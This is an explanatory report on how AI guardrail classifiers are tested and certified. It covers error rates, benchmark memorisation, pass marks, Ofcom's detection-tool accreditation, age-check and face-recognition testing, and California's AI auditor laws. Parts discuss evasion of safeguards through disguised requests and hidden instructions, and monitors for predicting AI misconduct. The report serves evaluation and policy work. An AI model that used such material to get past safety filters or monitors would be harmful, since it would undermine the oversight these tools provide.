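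Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on 300 harmless messages, but by the rule of three, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 1%. Running the same 300 messages five times adds little evidence. For the chatbot, a 1% rate would mean nearly 10,000 false flags a day.

Other comparisons from 2026 report quite different error rates for similar products. *TRACE* (2026) covers 18 guardrail models. One of them, PolyGuard-8B, did well on users' prompts, missing 9.58% of harmful ones and wrongly flagging 9.11% of harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues tested a PolyGuard model that wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless messages. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that four dedicated guardrail models on average raised fewer false alarms than general models, but could miss more harmful content when it fell outside their documented coverage.

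In *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues at Giskard, an AI company, tested ten moderation systems on real incidents instead of invented prompts. They ran the systems on 68 published chatbot failures and on 68 rewritten versions in which the chatbot behaved properly. OpenAI's free classifier flagged 8 of the failures and none of the safe versions. Microsoft's Azure service flagged 33 failures and one safe version. More than a third of the incidents they reviewed involved false or invented information, which most of these products don't try to detect, so the low scores partly reflect a mismatch between what operators need and what they can buy. The researchers warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

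Their results table also confuses two measures. It gives LLM Guard a "false positive rate" of 40.23%, which is its 35 false flags divided by all 87 of its flags, or one minus precision. The actual false positive rate is the 35 false flags divided by the 68 safe conversations, which is 51%.

Lakera's guardrail appears in several of these studies, and its results vary enormously:

| Source of the figures | What it covers | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
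|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera's documentation | Customers at full scale, after calibration | Not given | Below 0.5% |
| Mariaccia and colleagues | General misuse requests | 43% to 90% of plainly worded requests, by category | 10.1% |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | Real chatbot failures and corrected versions | 56% | 49% |
| Waibl and colleagues | Disguised requests | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Waibl and colleagues | Hidden instructions to the model | 95.6% | 14.4% |

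These figures could all be correct. The product changed between 2025 and 2026, and the researchers used their own settings, while Lakera's figure describes customers who had adjusted theirs. The 81.9% also depends heavily on Waibl and colleagues' rule that a harmless request in a suspicious disguise counts as harmless. A security company might reasonably count the disguise as an attack, which would turn most of those false alarms into correct detections.

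For *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) found 13 security tools but tested only seven, because owners of closed products did not take part. Public comparisons therefore lean towards products that anyone can download or sign up for. A regulator could make access for testing a condition of approval.

### Familiar and unfamiliar messages

A classifier can score well on a test because its training data included the test prompts or similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guardrail models on both published prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard ranked first overall, but it classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones.

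Memorisation is one explanation for the drop. Another is that Young wrote many of the new prompts to be subtle, presenting harmful requests as research or business. The new set also had a higher share of harmful prompts (135 of 145, compared with about 800 of the 1,300 published ones), so a model that tends to let things through would do worse on it even if it had memorised nothing. Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of harmful messages in BELLS-O, where the harm was always obvious and many of the messages were new, which suggests that subtlety explains a good part of the drop. The result is worrying for a buyer either way, because not everyone in distress says so plainly.

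Fomin, who works at the agent-security company Zenity, separated the two effects more cleanly by training classifiers on a collection of 18 datasets and testing them in two ways. The usual method takes test messages from the same datasets as the training messages. The stricter method tests the classifier on a dataset that was left out of its training. One classifier's score fell from 0.996 under the usual method to 0.912 under the stricter one, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Across four underlying models, the gap was between 8 and 16.5 points. This was partly because the classifiers had learned to recognise the datasets. If every message in an email archive is harmless, for example, a classifier can learn to treat any message that looks like an email as more likely to be safe.

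*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company Protect AI got a perfect score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 unseen cases. However, the researchers were proposing a rival detector. The product was also built to catch attacks that hijack a model's instructions, while the unseen cases came from a collection of harmful and harmless requests, so this may be another example of testing a product on something it wasn't built to detect.

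A test can also favour a product by accident, depending on who or what wrote the test messages. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious when a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful messages in an early run. Another Mistral model had written some of the messages. After a different company's model reworded them, the small model's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

A laboratory needs a test set that the vendor has never seen, drawn from sources that the vendor did not train on. It also has to replace the test messages from time to time, because a vendor that submits its product repeatedly can tune it to the results.

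### What to settle before the test

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in February 2025, recommends that developers of advanced models begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve, against whom and on what assumptions. The developer should then list its safeguards and gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting or reviewing the evidence. It should also plan regular retests, because new ways around a safeguard keep appearing. Finally, it should decide whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, and ideally show its reasoning to outsiders. The order is sensible, but the developer sets its own requirements, so a regulator that adopted the process would need to set them instead.

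A laboratory first has to define harm in a way that covers awkward cases. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) found that people labelling messages disagreed more about culturally specific content than about general topics. Criticism of Thailand's royal family, for example, seemed safe to some and unsafe to others. The researchers labelled such cases "sensitive", then counted them as safe in a user's message and harmful in a model's reply. Another laboratory could do the opposite and get different error rates from the same software. For self-harm, the laboratory would have to specify in writing whether song lyrics, jokes and memories of a past crisis count. At least two people should label each message separately, and the laboratory should report how often they disagreed.

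Accreditors need separate results for each language. Tasawong and colleagues tested classifiers on the same general content in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Their score combines precision and detection across all thresholds, and 100 is perfect. OpenAI's classifier scored 88.0 in English and 78.3 in the Southeast Asian languages, while Lakera's scored 82.4 and 72.6. Scores were lowest in Tamil and Burmese. An average across languages would hide these differences, just as an average across users can hide errors that affect particular groups. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, cites earlier evidence that Google's Perspective tool wrongly flagged LGBTQIA+ communities and people arguing against hate.

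The vendor should declare the threshold before it sees any results, so that it can't pick whichever setting looks best on the test messages. It should also choose the threshold deliberately rather than rely on the default. In tests by Tasawong and colleagues, two guardrail models worked best at a threshold of about 0.1, while the common default is 0.5. Some products also have modes that amount to different thresholds. Qwen3Guard's 94.9%, for example, came from its strict mode, which treats "controversial" content as harmful.

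The report should also name the exact version of the product, and sometimes of the AI model it protects. Some guardrails read the internal activity of that model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines what happens to these guardrails when the developer updates the model but leaves the guardrail's threshold unchanged. It counts a guardrail as damaged if its false alarm rate at least doubles or at least halves. A large drop in false alarms can mean that the guardrail has also begun to let more harmful content through.

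The laboratory has to decide whether to test the product alone or inside the operator's system. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tests the guardrail and the chatbot's model together on dangerous medical questions. OpenAI's classifier blocked only 46% of the harmful questions, but a model behind it can still refuse some of the rest. A classifier that did well on whole conversations can also do worse inside the operator's system if the software sends it one message at a time, because it loses the context it relied on.

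Testing in the operator's setting also gives a better estimate of how often problems will occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) recorded predictions for GPT-5.4 Thinking in advance, then compared them with a sample of real use from the second and third weeks after release. Predictions from simulated ordinary use were more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts. Difficult prompts are still better for finding weaknesses, but they are a bad guide to how many harmful messages will get through in ordinary use. A laboratory asked to find weaknesses and estimate that number would need two sets of messages.

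### What a pass mark could mean

The certificate in the chatbot example requires a miss rate of no more than 5 in 100. A laboratory could apply that limit to the observed rate, so a classifier that missed 3 of 100 messages would pass. Or it could require 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. Three misses in 100 would then fail, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.6%, while 30 misses in 1,000 would pass, with an upper limit of about 4%. The second rule costs more because it requires finding and labeling more messages, but it makes a vendor less likely to pass through luck on a small test.

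A vendor can meet a limit on misses by flagging nearly everything, so a pass mark also needs a limit on false alarms. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a comparison by the makers of one of the products in it, sets each product's threshold so that the product flags at most 5% (or 10%) of safe items, then counts the harmful items it catches. A regulator could use this method but would need different limits, because a 5% false alarm rate on the chatbot would mean about 50,000 false flags a day.

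*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a two-part standard for monitors that try to predict an AI model's misconduct before it happens. A monitor must miss no more than 25% of harmful cases, and at least 70% of its flags must be right when 8% of cases are harmful. The researchers call these limits lenient, but none of the models they tested met both. The standard has to specify the 8% because precision depends on the base rate. The chatbot's classifier would pass easily at 8%, with a precision of 89%, but fail at the chatbot's own base rate of 0.1%, where its precision is 8.7%.

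For filters against deliberate misuse, the limit could instead concern how much work it takes to evade them. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) uses this measure to connect test results to the decision to release a model. It would be an odd standard for the self-harm classifier, because most of the people it misses were not trying to hide anything.

Whatever form the pass mark takes, a certificate that reported only accuracy would mislead. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the classifier judges correctly, and on an ordinary day the chatbot's classifier is 99.0% accurate. Software that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, but would miss all 1,000 people at risk. The F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, is designed to be more informative but can also mislead. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) used it to rank products on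 80,000 Dutch prompts, with Cisco's in first place at 0.845. The chatbot's classifier would have an F1 score of 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, but 0.16 on its real traffic.

A more useful certificate might state that version 4.2 of the classifier, at a threshold of 0.7, missed 5% of 2,000 harmful English messages (95% interval 4.1% to 6.0%) and flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless ones (0.9% to 1.1%). It would also state that the test used a published definition of self-harm risk and messages the vendor had never seen. An operator that knew its own base rate could then work out how many people it would miss each day and how many staff it would need.

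## Existing schemes that certify detection and age-check tools

In a few fields, a public body or private scheme already approves the detection tools themselves, or tests them and publishes the results. The closest regime to one for guardrails is the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. Under the Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can send a social media or search service a "technology notice" ordering it to use accredited software against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. A notice about terrorism covers only public posts, but one about child abuse can also cover private messages. For child abuse, Ofcom can also order the service to do its best to develop or find suitable software, instead of requiring accredited software.

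The Act calls a product "accredited" where ISO and IEC would call it "certified". To accredit software, Ofcom or a body it appoints must find that the software meets minimum standards of accuracy. A minister approves and publishes those standards on Ofcom's advice.

### How the UK audit scores a tool

Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation*, which opened in December 2024, proposed two designs for accreditation. In the first, an assessor audits the developer's evidence about its product. The second adds an independent performance test for products that pass the audit. Ofcom rejected self-certification under either design because developers who report their own results can pick the flattering ones or test their software on data used to develop it.

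Ofcom recommended the audit alone in May 2026. The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) have four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Each principle has several objectives, and the developer answers a set of questions on each objective. An answer earns 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 if the evidence is missing or appears misleading. The score for an objective is:

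score = 100 × points earned / (5 × number of questions)

A product needs at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for every other objective and 60 for each principle. A developer with patchy evidence throughout would earn 1 point per question, score 20 and fail. The draft also requires a weighted average of at least 60 across the four principles, with maintainability counting for 10% and the others for 30% each. This requirement has no effect, because a product that scores at least 60 on every principle can't average less.

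Ofcom published illustrative questions alongside the draft that show what a pass might involve. Five cover performance metrics, so a developer needs full marks on four of them to reach 80. The first asks for the product's overall results, including its false alarm rate, and an answer earns 5 points only if someone independent has verified the results. A developer with unverified results could still score 84 by earning 1 point on that question and 5 on each of the others. Ofcom can change the questions, which are not part of the standards, and could close this gap by making independent verification a condition of passing.

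The draft sets no maximum miss rate or false alarm rate. If the vendor of the chatbot's self-harm classifier faced a similar audit, it could get the same score with a 5% miss rate as a rival with a 15% miss rate, provided that both documented their rates equally carefully and showed that their products suited the intended use. Ofcom has a reason for this flexibility, since a service that sends every flag to human reviewers can accept more false alarms than one that removes content automatically. Even so, a buyer learns little from accreditation about how often a product fails.

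### Why Ofcom left out independent testing

An independent test would have needed a pass mark, and Ofcom considered two ways to set one. CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, called them "prescribed" and "benchmarked" in its consultation response. A prescribed mark is a fixed number, such as a false alarm rate of no more than 0.1%. A benchmarked mark depends on how well comparable products do on the same test. Ofcom preferred benchmarking because it had found no agreed accuracy standard for such tools anywhere, and participants in a 2023 Ofcom workshop thought fixed thresholds would be too inflexible. A benchmark can rise as products improve, but if every product in a category is poor, the least bad ones may pass.

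The test data would have been harder to arrange than the pass mark. Few organisations may lawfully hold child abuse images, and those that do need secure premises and strict controls. The consultancy PUBLIC estimated the costs for Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025):

| Design | Set-up cost | Yearly cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |
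| Audit and independent testing | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Testing would therefore multiply the set-up cost by about five and roughly double the running cost. PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants in each accreditation period. Ofcom gave cost as one reason for leaving testing out, and worried that an expensive, complicated process would put off developers, who don't have to apply.

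Some respondents suggested that, as a cheaper compromise, developers could run their own tests on a common set of data. Ofcom replied that nobody could easily tell whether a developer had run the test honestly, or had processed the data before or after it to improve the result. That is a good argument for using an outside tester, but it applies equally to the results that developers will submit for the audit. An auditor can judge whether a test was well designed and documented, but would have to repeat it to check whether the results are true.

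Ofcom can still consider an independent test of whether the product suits the particular service before it sends a notice. For some products, this could be the first time anyone other than the developer measures performance.

In May 2026, Ofcom had not decided whether to do the accrediting itself. Google wanted any outside accreditor to prove that it neither develops detection technology nor has links to companies that do. It also feared that handing over details of safety systems would help offenders evade them. The National Crime Agency asked for open procedures for dealing with conflicts of interest and, if Ofcom appointed several accreditors, a check that they applied the standards consistently. Ofcom agreed that these points would matter.

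Ofcom also had to decide whether to accredit individual products or whole techniques, such as hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Cyacomb, which makes detection software, argued that the Act might allow Ofcom to accredit a technique. Ofcom chose individual products. It thought Parliament would have been clearer if it had meant whole techniques, and that approving a technique could undermine the standards, which are meant to ensure that developers have checked the accuracy of their own products. But a product changes with each update, and the proposed accreditation would last four years. *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape*, PUBLIC's 2023 review of 11 schemes in other fields, found that schemes requiring periodic renewal often required it every year. In a later study, PUBLIC suggested tying accreditation to a version, so that a significantly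 changed product would need a new accreditation before Ofcom could require its use, though this would mean defining what counts as a significant change.

### Privacy and encryption

The strongest objections concerned end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. The social network X told Ofcom that an end-to-end encrypted service cannot scan for specific content without compromising the encryption, and another respondent wanted Ofcom to automatically reject any product that would undermine it. The charity Chayn warned of new security risks for users. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, pointed to attacks that reconstruct images from their fingerprints. Several respondents wanted accreditation to include a human rights assessment.

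Ofcom answered that accreditation measures accuracy in the abstract. Ofcom will consider privacy, freedom of expression and less intrusive alternatives when it decides whether to send a notice, because it will not know the service, content and product involved until then. It also argued that accuracy standards protect users' rights, since inaccurate software flags lawful messages. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, agreed that a robust standard should support compliance with data protection law.

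The reply makes legal sense, since the same software may be acceptable on public posts and unacceptable on private messages. But it doesn't address the technical objection. If scanning has to happen on users' phones, a product may need to run on old devices with little memory, and Ofcom can't judge much about how well it would work there from accuracy figures measured on a server. Ofcom added questions about performance across devices, but these help only if developers test on such devices. Ofcom accepted that suitable technology may not exist yet.

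Ofcom also refused to make its accreditation a general quality mark. The Internet Watch Foundation and the NSPCC, two child protection charities, had asked for a publicly recognised certificate to encourage developers to apply. Ofcom said accreditation means only that Ofcom could consider requiring the product in a notice, and is not an endorsement. Developers told PUBLIC that they would be willing to take part depending on commercial benefits such as credibility and easier sales, so they will probably advertise the accreditation as an endorsement anyway.

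The UK government published its final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* on 4 September 2026. By mid-November, Ofcom had not announced any accredited product, according to Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026). PUBLIC had estimated that setting up a scheme would take 6 to 14 months and each accreditation 4 to 9 months. On those estimates, if Ofcom began the set-up only in September, the first product would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028.

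Separate rules that Ofcom finalised in November may bring detection tools into wide use sooner. They require large platforms to look for child abuse images in public content, including previously unseen images, and would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom said it has no power over users' devices, so the rules don't require scanning on phones. But Martin notes that Ofcom left the question of private messages to technology notices. Ofcom also dropped a plan for automatic fraud detection because it had high confidence only in tools for child abuse images.

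### Age checks

Ofcom does not have to accredit age-check products, so vendors rely on voluntary certificates. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that UKAS accredits, tests products and certifies them for a fee. The feasibility study for Ofcom mentions the scheme as a possible model for handling appeals.

The international standard for age-check tools, ISO/IEC 27566-1, came out in December 2025 and distinguishes three methods. Age verification relies on a date of birth from a trustworthy record, such as a passport. Age estimation uses a face or another physical or behavioural trait to estimate age. Age inference draws a conclusion about age from a fact about the person, such as holding a credit card. The standard provides a framework for describing how a product works, how well it performs and how it protects privacy and security. It does not set one acceptable error rate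 for all uses, so a regulator or service must choose its own.

The Australian government paid for a trial of age-check tools before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. The Age Check Certification Scheme ran the trial, which covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, all of which had volunteered. It compared vendors' claims with how their products worked, and had school pupils try some of the products. It did not pass or fail products. The final report concluded that age checks could work in Australia and that no single method suited every service.

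The error figures were less reassuring for people near the legal age limit. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in June 2025 that face scans had estimated pupils' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases. An 18-month error is enough to let a child of fourteen and a half into a service for people aged 16 and over, and in the other 15% of cases the error was larger. A service can ask for an identity document from anyone whose estimate is close to the limit, but then many people who are old enough have to show one too.

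The scheme's chief executive, Tony Allen, directed the trial and had also edited the international standard. The government got an experienced tester, but the same company had a leading role in writing the standard, running the trial and selling certificates. A favourable report on age checks was also likely to increase demand for the company's services. This doesn't show that the figures were wrong, but they would be easier to trust if a second laboratory had repeated some of the tests.

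### Spoof detection and face recognition

A child can defeat a face-based age check by holding up a photograph of an adult, so vendors add software that tries to tell a live face from a photo, video or mask. ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test this software but does not set a pass mark. The tester presents fakes and real people to the software, and reports how often it accepts each type of fake and how often it rejects a real person.

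Private laboratories carry out the tests, and the vendor pays. iBeta, a laboratory in Colorado, is accredited through a programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). iBeta groups attacks into levels by the money and skill they need, starting with cheap fakes such as printed photos. To pass the first level, a product must stop every attack. However, a product that stopped 150 out of 150 attacks of one type could still let through about 2% of such attacks in use. iBeta's confirmation letters also report only passes, so a buyer can't see how many products failed or how many times a vendor tried. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in technology, sets its own error limits and uses laboratories that it approves.

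NIST tests face recognition software itself, at no charge to developers. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using large collections of photos that the developers never see. The photos come from sources such as visa applications and police records. NIST publishes each product's error rates under the developer's name. It doesn't issue a certificate or set a pass mark, so buyers decide which error rates they can accept. Developers can submit new versions, and the published tables show whether the software has improved.

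Because NIST holds the data and the software, it can run tests that a vendor might not pay a laboratory to run. In 2019 it tested 189 face recognition programs from 99 developers for differences in accuracy between groups of people. Many of the programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others. NIST has also tested spoof detection and age estimation. In the age tests, published in 2024, the best program's average error on visa photos was 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best program a decade earlier.

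One respondent to the UK consultation recommended NIST's face tests as a model and praised their speed. Ofcom replied to this and similar suggestions that it had studied other schemes but knew of no regulator that had tried to accredit tools for detecting terrorism or child abuse content. The difficulty of holding test data may be a more important difference, since NIST can keep millions of visa photos but a collection of child abuse images needs special legal authority.

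### What would carry over to guardrails

| Scheme | Who tests | Who pays | Are test data secret? | Is there a pass mark? | How often are products retested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's accreditation | The developer; an assessor grades its evidence | The developer pays for its tests | No common test set | Yes, for evidence; no fixed error rate | Every four years, as proposed |
| Age Check Certification Scheme | The scheme | The vendor | Depends on the test | Depends on the standard used | Repeat checks while the certificate lasts |
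| Australian age-check trial | The same company, for the government | Taxpayers | Yes, for tests with new volunteers | No | Once |
| Spoof-detection laboratories | An accredited private laboratory | The vendor | Partly; the types of attack are often known | Yes, set by the laboratory or certifier | When the vendor orders a new test |
| NIST's face recognition tests | A government body | Taxpayers | Yes | No | When the developer sends a new version |

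A regulator of guardrails could copy NIST's practice of publishing every result under the vendor's name. Customers could then compare products on the same test and choose a miss rate and false alarm rate that suit them, and a vendor could not hide a bad result by showing only a good one from another laboratory. If taxpayers also funded the tests, vendors would not have to pay the tester, but the government would need money to replace the test messages and staff who understand guardrails.

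Keeping the test material secret would be harder for guardrails than for face recognition. NIST runs face recognition software on its own machines, but many guardrail vendors offer only an online service. A laboratory testing such a service would have to send its secret messages to the vendor, which could find them in its logs and tune the product before the next test. The regulator could require the vendor to supply a copy that runs on the laboratory's computers, though this may be difficult for a product that relies on a very large model. Alternatively, the laboratory could use each message only once, but it would then have to keep finding new ones.

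Correct answers are also easier to establish for faces and ages than for messages. A pupil has a date of birth, and two photos either show the same person or don't. Trained people can disagree about whether "they'd all be better off" signals a risk of self-harm. Ofcom has the same problem with terrorism content, which has no universally accepted definition. Even with written definitions, a guardrail's measured error rates would depend partly on the judgement of the people who labelled the messages.

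The levels of attack used to test spoof detection would be useful for testing guardrails that face deliberate misuse. A laboratory could report separately on simple rewording, published ways of disguising a request, and several days of work by a skilled attacker. But a pass against a fixed list of attacks would go out of date much sooner for a guardrail than for a spoof detector, because a new disguise can be shared online within minutes, while a better mask takes materials and time to make.

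Ofcom's separation of the product from the place where it runs would also work well for AI safety tools. A regulator could first approve the self-harm classifier in general, then require a test inside the chatbot, with that chatbot's users, languages and threshold. The four-year period would be too long for guardrails, since a vendor may replace the underlying model several times before it ends. Approving each version would be safer, with a short retest for small changes and a full one for a new model.

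## Laws and programmes for approving AI auditors

Ofcom can accredit a piece of detection software without licensing the company that makes it. Most of the AI laws that American legislators passed or proposed in 2026 work the other way round. They set conditions for firms that audit AI companies and put few or no duties on firms that sell safety tools. If a vendor sold the chatbot operator its self-harm classifier and did nothing else, it would not need approval under any of these five texts:

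| Text | Status | Who approves the assessor? | Must any company hire one? | Does it reach a firm that only sells a guardrail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Law; register due by January 2029 | The state registers auditors but does not test their skill | No | No |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | A state agency designates IVOs | No | No, though the firm may ask an IVO to assess its product |
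| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in January 2028 | Nobody | Yes, the largest developers | No |
| Virginia SB 384 and HB 797 | Licensing plan replaced by a study | A state agency would have licensed IVOs | No | It had a definition for some such firms but no duties |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | The Commerce Department would license IVOs | Yes, large developers | Only if an IVO used it as a subcontractor |

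### California's register of auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment of AI, CIO Dive reported. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

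A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems around an AI model that a company needs in order to comply with state law. For example, a 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the chatbot in the running example fell under that law, an outside firm hired to audit the protocol would have to register. The classifier's vendor would not have to register, even if the whole protocol depended on its product. The laboratory that measured the classifier's miss rate for the vendor probably wouldn't have to either, because it tested a product and not an operator's compliance.

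To register, an auditor files its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure, which must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy or reliability of its methods. This could be the most useful document on the register, because buyers could compare how auditors justify their methods, but auditors may black out trade secrets.

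AB 1405 does not require an examination, nor does it require the agency to check the procedure before issuing a registration number. Registration therefore has the legal force of a licence but involves little more checking than an ordinary register does. Auditors must show the number in all their advertising. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but a buyer who has seen only the advertisement won't have seen that statement.

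Registered auditors must meet standards of conduct. An audit team must collectively have the skills the audit requires, and the auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Few such standards exist for guardrails, so this duty is weakest where buyers need it most. The agency may also add its own professional standards.

The auditor's report must cover the scope of the audit, its results and the evidence for them, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also describe what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its access, so a reader could tell an audit of paperwork from an audit of a running system. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company it audited, so a company that dislikes a report can keep it private and hire another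 auditor.

AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to commission an audit. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, found that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, despite several attempts. An early version of the companion chatbot law included such a requirement. Two other chatbot bills pending at the time would require annual audits and have the Attorney General set standards for the auditors.

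The analysis suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit. It quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. They wanted auditors to be "standards-bound professionals" who would face consequences for misconduct, and called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". These groups represent companies that would be audited, so they had other reasons to object, but they were right about the lack of standards. California has now set rules for the profession before creating much demand for it. Auditors have time to prepare, but they may find it hard to gain experience if nobody has to hire them.

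BABL AI, which sells AI audits, supported the bill, and its chief executive, Shea Brown, testified for it in 2025. Registration would give such firms a visible credential and shut out competitors that don't register. This commercial interest doesn't make BABL AI's case for clear rules wrong, but an existing audit firm is likely to prefer entry rules it can easily meet.

### Self-review and changing sides

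Under AB 1405, an auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The audited company can still pay the auditor, because "reasonable compensation" is not by itself a disqualifying interest. AB 1405 does not expressly ban a fee that depends on the result, though the general rule on independence would probably prohibit one.

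The ban on self-review is more specific: an auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company it audits. The classifier's vendor therefore could not sell the chatbot operator an audit of the protocol that uses its classifier. The vendor could argue that it developed the classifier for all its customers and not "for the auditee", but this argument looks weak because the clause bans auditors from evaluating any of their own work and lists such systems only as examples.

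The self-review clause is harder to apply to corporate groups such as CrowdStrike, which is buying both a filter maker and a testing company. If one subsidiary sold a customer the filter and another audited that customer, the auditor could argue that it was not reviewing its own work, since the clause does not mention affiliates. The agency might still object under the general independence rule, and it could settle the question in advance by regulation.

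Two rules deal with people who change employers. An auditing firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for what the firm is now auditing. An individual also may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor could seek a job there as soon as the audit ends. Someone who hopes to do that has a reason to be lenient during the audit, even if they obey the ban on negotiating a job before it ends.

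Licensed accountants must register, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow California's accountancy law and the ethical code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. One advantage is that accountants who break the rules could lose their licence. However, the exemption also covers the law's requirement that the audit team have the necessary expertise. The accountants' code requires competence too, but that general duty was not written for work such as judging whether test messages resemble what distressed people write.

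If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has violated the law, it notifies the accountant and the state Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. For other auditors, the agency may investigate reports of misconduct itself. Anyone can submit a report through the agency's website, and an auditor may not stop employees from reporting with reasonable cause or punish them for it. A violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must explain why and give it a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

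The agency keeps misconduct reports for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, and can share them with other agencies. It doesn't have to publish the reports, announce when it removes an auditor, inspect auditors routinely or repeat any of their work. Enforcement depends on complaints, and a careless audit that clears the client may not prompt one, because the client is happy with the result and outsiders may never see the report. The auditor's own staff are therefore the most likely to report it.

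### California's independent verification organizations

The second California law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a higher status for some auditors. The same agency will designate auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its application requirements, its criteria and its procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law doesn't set a date for the first designation.

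This involves a judgement of competence, unlike the register. An applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and documents that let the agency verify its application. Grounds for suspension that the agency must consider include misleading statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must also report every year on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence.

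IVOs may accept payment from the companies they assess "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The laboratory in the running example could charge the vendor $50,000 for a test, but could not charge $30,000 for a fail and $70,000 for a pass. The clause rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but the vendor could still take next year's $50,000 to a different laboratory if it disliked the result.

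SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies with strong systems have the most to gain from volunteering, so a list of assessed products could make the market look safer than it is.

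The law began as a bill providing for private bodies that would certify AI models and give their developers some protection in court. By mid-2026, the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission that would write two tiers of safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. The final law drops the commission and the two tiers, and instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to report their findings to the legislature.

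Dropping the commission answered the objection, but it also removed the body that would have written common tests. Each IVO proposes its own metrics and methods, and the agency decides whether they are good enough. Buyers will be able to compare results from different IVOs only if the agency requires comparable methods.

Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that AI companies cannot be trusted to evaluate themselves. In Fathom's model, government sets outcome standards, licensed organizations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies that opt in gain a trusted signal and legal clarity. California adopted only part of this model. It will approve the organizations that do the checking, but it has not committed to setting the standards, and a court will treat an audit only as relevant evidence.

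Supporters of the earlier version included Eticas, which sells AI audits, and the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wanted a baseline for who can credibly evaluate AI. TechNet, a trade group, opposed it. It pointed to a separate IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and feared that companies would face incompatible "best practices" in different states. A voluntary scheme reduces that burden, but the burden could return if big customers or insurers began to insist on one state's IVOs.

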